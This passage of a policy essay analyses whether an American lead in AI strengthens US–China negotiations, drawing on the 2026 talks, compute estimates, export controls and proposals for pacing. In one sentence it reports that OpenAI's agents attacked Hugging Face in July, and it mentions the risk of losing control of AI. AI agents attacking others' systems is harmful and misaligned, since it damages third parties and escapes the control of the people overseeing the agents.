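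Libya shows why a target might expect that. In 2003 Muammar Gaddafi obtained American assurances against regime change before dismantling his nuclear program. Eight years later the United States intervened militarily against his government. Cebul and colleagues describe the intervention as arguably a breach of those assurances.

### Can a reputation for restraint make up for power?

The most encouraging result for a front-runner is that keeping a single earlier deal with Vietnam for five years raised trust in China's assurance by more than military superiority lowered it, without making China's threat less believable. A country that expects to lead in AI could start building such a record now by keeping smaller agreements when it has the power to demand more.

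But such a record would not remove the type shift problem. Cebul and colleagues give the example of Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, who took no territory from Austria after defeating it and tried to convince other powers that Germany wanted nothing more. This calmed Germany's neighbors until his successors undermined his efforts.

Voters could make a promise of restraint more believable if they punished leaders who broke it. Cebul and colleagues cite evidence from Levy and others that leaders suffer politically at home when they enter a conflict after publicly promising to stay out. They also note doubts about how useful such penalties are as signals.

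### War games about AI

War games can give players the roles and choices that officials would have in an AI crisis, but they are weaker tests of cause and effect. To find out whether falling behind caused the fighting in the war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, the organizers would need to run the same scenario many times with different players, changing only the size of the lead. Also, if the rules state that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive advantage, the players cannot doubt it, though Chinese leaders might.

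## What the US–China AI talks of 2026 show

In 2026, American and Chinese officials formally discussed the risks of AI for the first time in two years. Their talks are a better guide than a war game to how an American lead affects negotiations, because the officials had real chips, companies and voters to worry about. But nobody can know how the talks would have gone with a smaller lead, and a trade dispute and several alarming AI incidents were also influencing both governments.

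US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who handles both AI and economic talks with Beijing, thinks the US lead in AI made the talks possible. On May 14, during a summit in Beijing, he told CNBC (2026) that the two governments could have "fulsome discussions" about AI "because we are in the lead". He doubted they would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead. In June he said China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead, "so we have to stay ahead" (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

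The May version suggests that the lead made the United States comfortable enough to talk, while the June version suggests that it made China interested. Either could be true. But Bessent was comparing an American lead with a Chinese one. He did not say that a larger American lead would produce a better agreement, as the case for waiting requires.

### The size of the lead in 2026

Just before the May summit, Chris McGuire, who led AI policy toward China on President Biden's National Security Council, wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that China was eight months behind. In late November, commentator Michael Parekh's *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026) put the US lead at three to six months and suggested that new American restrictions could stretch it to nine. These are rough estimates by different people, so they cannot show a trend, and they provide no evidence that the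 lead was growing between May and September, when the talks produced their first results.

The gap in computing power is much wider. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI data centers in China. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to measure the cooling units on each building and work out how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's sales to judge which chips were there, and estimated that the working chips had about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times as much.

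By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips, the main type at Horinger. Together they would equal about 690,000 H100s at the performance Cottier and Bye assume, which is less than Colossus 2 alone. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, mostly because of export controls.

Even a lead in hardware is hard for outsiders to measure precisely. Cottier and Bye estimate Horinger's capacity at between 36,000 and 141,000 H100s, a roughly fourfold range.

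Chinese companies narrow the gap by renting foreign chips. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post, they had remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2026 and could have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is 12 times Horinger's capacity and not far below Colossus 2's. This access helps explain why China is only months behind in models despite being so far behind in chips, and why the United States began to restrict rentals in November.

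### What the two governments agreed

The table lists the main meetings in order.

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What they wrote down | What they left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May 13–15 | To hold government talks on AI | China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan on May 19 | The agenda |
| New York, September 20 | To continue the dialogue, after a US proposal for incident alerts | Only general press statements | How the alerts would work |
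| Washington, September 23–25 | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Nearly identical sentences in each government's statement | Which incidents to report, and in what detail |
| Shenzhen, November 19 | To keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | No text of the agreement | Which decisions it covers, and how to check |

None of these meetings produced a commitment to slow AI development, limit training runs or accept inspections.

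After the May summit, Bessent named the planned talks on AI "protocols" as one of the summit's three most important achievements, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. He had told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists. Beijing formally announced the dialogue first. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the foreign ministry's confirmation, while Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had confirmed it only informally. Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the summit and found that both claimed "stability" but meant different things by it.

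The September agreement is the most substantial. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) is the American text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it alongside the Chinese one. In both texts, the governments promise a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI of every kind. The Chinese text, however, calls it AI. Berkowitz also points out that neither side has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report.

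In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that the two sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Such an exchange could help both countries prevent accidents and would give them some practice discussing what their models can do. But sharing test methods would not oblige either country to hold back a model that failed.

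Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement in two ways in an interview quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The second version would allow many autonomous weapons. A written text might have settled which version was correct, but Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement.

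### Did the lead bring China to the talks?

The United States was also ahead in May 2024, when the Biden administration held the first AI talks with China in Geneva. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted to end export controls. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical. Even so, the two governments agreed that November to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. They then held no formal talks on AI risks for about 18 months.

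The US led in AI throughout this period, so its lead alone cannot explain why the talks stopped and restarted. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue. The delay may therefore have had as much to do with Washington's priorities as with Beijing's view of the lead.

Fear of a shared danger fits the timing better. In April 2026, Anthropic began a limited release of Mythos, a model that could find unknown security flaws in every major operating system. Banks and other companies rushed to repair their software, and officials worried that criminals or terrorists would use the model (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Bessent's proposed protocol on non-state actors addressed that worry. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, so the attack cannot have caused the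 May agreement to talk, but it may have made a channel for reporting incidents seem more urgent by September. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes AI's place at the top of that summit's agenda to concern about catastrophic risks.

This explanation does not entirely rule out Bessent's. Mythos was an American model, and Chinese officials could see it both as a danger to everyone and as a weapon that the United States had and China did not. If they feared it more as a weapon, the American lead did help. The two governments' public statements do not show which fear was stronger.

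Trade is another possible reason. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that in September the same officials discussed AI, tariffs and rare earths, minerals used in many electronic products. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists the other results of the summit: a two-month extension of the trade truce, plans to cut tariffs on about $30 billion of goods, and Chinese purchases of American coal. China had restricted its rare-earth exports the year before in response to American tariffs, and the US government was still trying to restore shipments to what it considered an appropriate level.

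The United States came to the talks ahead in AI but needing something that China controlled. The AI dialogue may have been a small part of a larger bargain between two countries that could each hurt the other. If so, it is poor evidence of what a dominant country could obtain.

Chinese state media and other commentators gave nearly the opposite explanation to Bessent's. In July, after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai, they said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). Each side was telling its own public that the other was negotiating out of weakness. Governments have good reason to say this whether or not it is true, so neither explanation deserves much weight without other evidence.

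Bessent himself said the Shenzhen agreement had "nothing to do with competition". If he is right, the most important result he claimed for the November meeting did not depend on who was ahead. The Shenzhen agreement, the 2024 nuclear agreement and the incident channel all help to prevent a disaster that neither side wants, and none requires the weaker side to give up its chance of catching up.

### Would the front-runner want a deal?

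Proponents of a lead assume that the United States will use it to make an offer. At the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He told reporters he would "leave it exactly where it is" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). He had already resisted calls to slow development because he thought slowing down would help China catch up (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

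Trump's objection is strong against a slowdown by the United States alone. But if both countries paused for six months, an eight-month lead would still be eight months when they resumed. The objection applies to a mutual pause only if China would cheat, or would gain more than the United States from whatever work the pause allowed.

In June, Bessent ranked China getting ahead as a bigger risk than AI's dangers to safety or jobs. An administration that thinks this way will be very reluctant to give up any of its lead for an agreement. Proponents of negotiating from strength could reply that a lead of a few months is too short to risk, and that a president with a two-year lead would concede more. That is possible, but "we have to stay ahead" does not specify how large a lead would be enough, just as Dean Acheson's "situations of strength" did not specify how much strength would be enough.

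Trump's tone softened in November, when he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A government that holds both positions could still agree to a hotline, but it would have trouble agreeing to limits on its own companies.

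### What China says it wants

Chinese officials describe China and the United States as equals. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called them "two leading AI powers" that should work together to develop and govern the technology. Bessent instead calls them "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers". In September the Chinese ministry called for open and inclusive development of AI for everyone. This language appeals to countries that want access to AI and worry that American rules would keep it from them.

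Some Chinese experts welcome the talks. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and said the May summit had given AI a more pragmatic place in the two countries' strategic dialogue. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on crisis management and regular contact between officials was an effort to make stability last beyond the leaders' personal relationship.

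Limits on AI are much less welcome than meetings about it. Sullivan says Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to restrict any capability as "a trap". Mark Beall, the former Pentagon AI official who wrote the Townhall article, heard the same suspicion in the Beijing remark about how nuclear cooperation had ended for the Soviet Union.

Chinese military thinkers have set out the view behind this remark at greater length. McGuire reports that leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army regard arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and think that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. They have some evidence for the first point, since the START I treaty favored the United States. The Soviet Union broke up five months after signing it. The treaty did not cause the breakup, which had much more to do with the economy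 and with nationalism in the Soviet republics. But a Chinese official who believes that concessions weakened the Soviet Union will see a generous offer from a United States that is far ahead as the start of the same process.

Beall's Chinese counterparts also complained about export controls, limits on remote computing and blacklists of companies, always in that order, and then asked to move the conversation from competition to managing risk. Beall concludes that American policy is working. However, a country that only wanted the pressure to stop would make the same request. Beall says the Geneva talks "produced nothing because there was no leverage", but he overlooks the nuclear agreement that followed six months later.

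### Export controls as leverage

Chips give the United States leverage only if China wants them and believes it can get them by cooperating. In May, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. By November, Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind.

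Chinese companies were meanwhile renting foreign chips on a very large scale, so they had not lost interest in computing power. Orders may have been few because Beijing does not want its companies to depend on a product Washington can withhold. Chinese commentators expected further American curbs to push the country toward self-sufficiency. If they are right, each new restriction hurts China now but makes a later offer to lift it less valuable. Self-sufficiency would take years because Huawei is so far behind, so the United States has time to use this leverage but cannot keep it indefinitely.

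American experts who disagree about much else often want to keep chips out of the negotiations. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should reject any trade of "chips for safety", as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiating over export controls or access to American models. They also recommend that each side send technical experts along with senior officials, to avoid repeating Geneva.

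This is sensible advice for getting useful meetings, but it also removes from the talks the concession that Chinese officials have asked for most often. Beijing needs nothing in return for reporting accidents or keeping models away from terrorists, since it benefits from both. It would probably want something in return for limiting its best models, and Goldstein and Salib's plan to trade throttling for pacing is one of the few that include a specific offer.

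On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Xi met Trump anyway, and Bessent announced the agreement on military decisions the next day. The pressure evidently did not stop the talks, but it is harder to argue that it helped, because the agreement did not require either government to give up anything the new rules had put at risk.

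### Maximum pressure or pacing now

McGuire's article contains the most complete argument for waiting. He would limit the talks to safety and pair them with a "maximum pressure" campaign that closes every loophole in the export controls. He thinks this could widen the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. If the Chinese government saw the gap growing and regarded American AI as a serious threat, he argues, it would value even modest limits on that AI. He expects China to comply despite having little leverage, because superior American AI would help detect cheating and the United States could punish it.

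McGuire's plan gives China a reason to keep its promises, but he does not explain what would hold the United States to its own modest limits, which are all that China would receive. The plan also requires Beijing to become badly frightened of a power shift and then negotiate, while bargaining models predict that a state in that position may use force. McGuire is probably right that China will resist real constraints while it thinks it can catch up, but it is much less certain that China would accept them after giving up that hope.

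McGuire's own historical example suggests that a close call mattered more than a lead. He argues that nuclear talks with Moscow produced nothing of substance until the Cuban missile crisis, and that the two sides agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban within nine months of it. The United States had a huge nuclear advantage both before and after the crisis, but only afterward had both governments come close to a catastrophe. McGuire gives China's lack of such an experience with the United States as one reason it distrusts arms control. He rejects waiting for an AI equivalent because it could be terrible, but a near miss might do more for an agreement than another ten months of lead.

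Beall proposes a "competition floor", a short list of dangers on which the two countries would cooperate while competing without restraint on everything else. The list would include the use of AI as a weapon and the loss of control over it. The agreements of 2026 look much like an early version of this. But the same models matter to both the cooperation and the competition. If competition makes developers rush a dangerous system, a government cannot fully deal with the danger without addressing the competition.

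Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz gave different advice in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), two weeks before the Washington summit. They wanted the two governments to use the September dialogue to explore pacing, find a way to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. They hoped this would create enough room to keep AI under human control despite the competition.

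The United States would give up much less by exploring a mutual slowdown than by beginning one, and it would learn something from China's answer. McGuire would object that China uses such talks to seek technology and that nobody could verify a deal. China's foreign ministry also dismissed that month the companies' appeals to slow down. But the Trump administration had rejected a slowdown too, so the year's diplomacy did not test whether Beijing would accept a mutual one that also gave it something it wanted.

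Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have tariff cuts and the trade truce to settle. An agreement there on real limits to AI development would be strong evidence against McGuire's view that a much larger lead has to come first. Another agreement to keep talking would fit almost every explanation of the talks so far.
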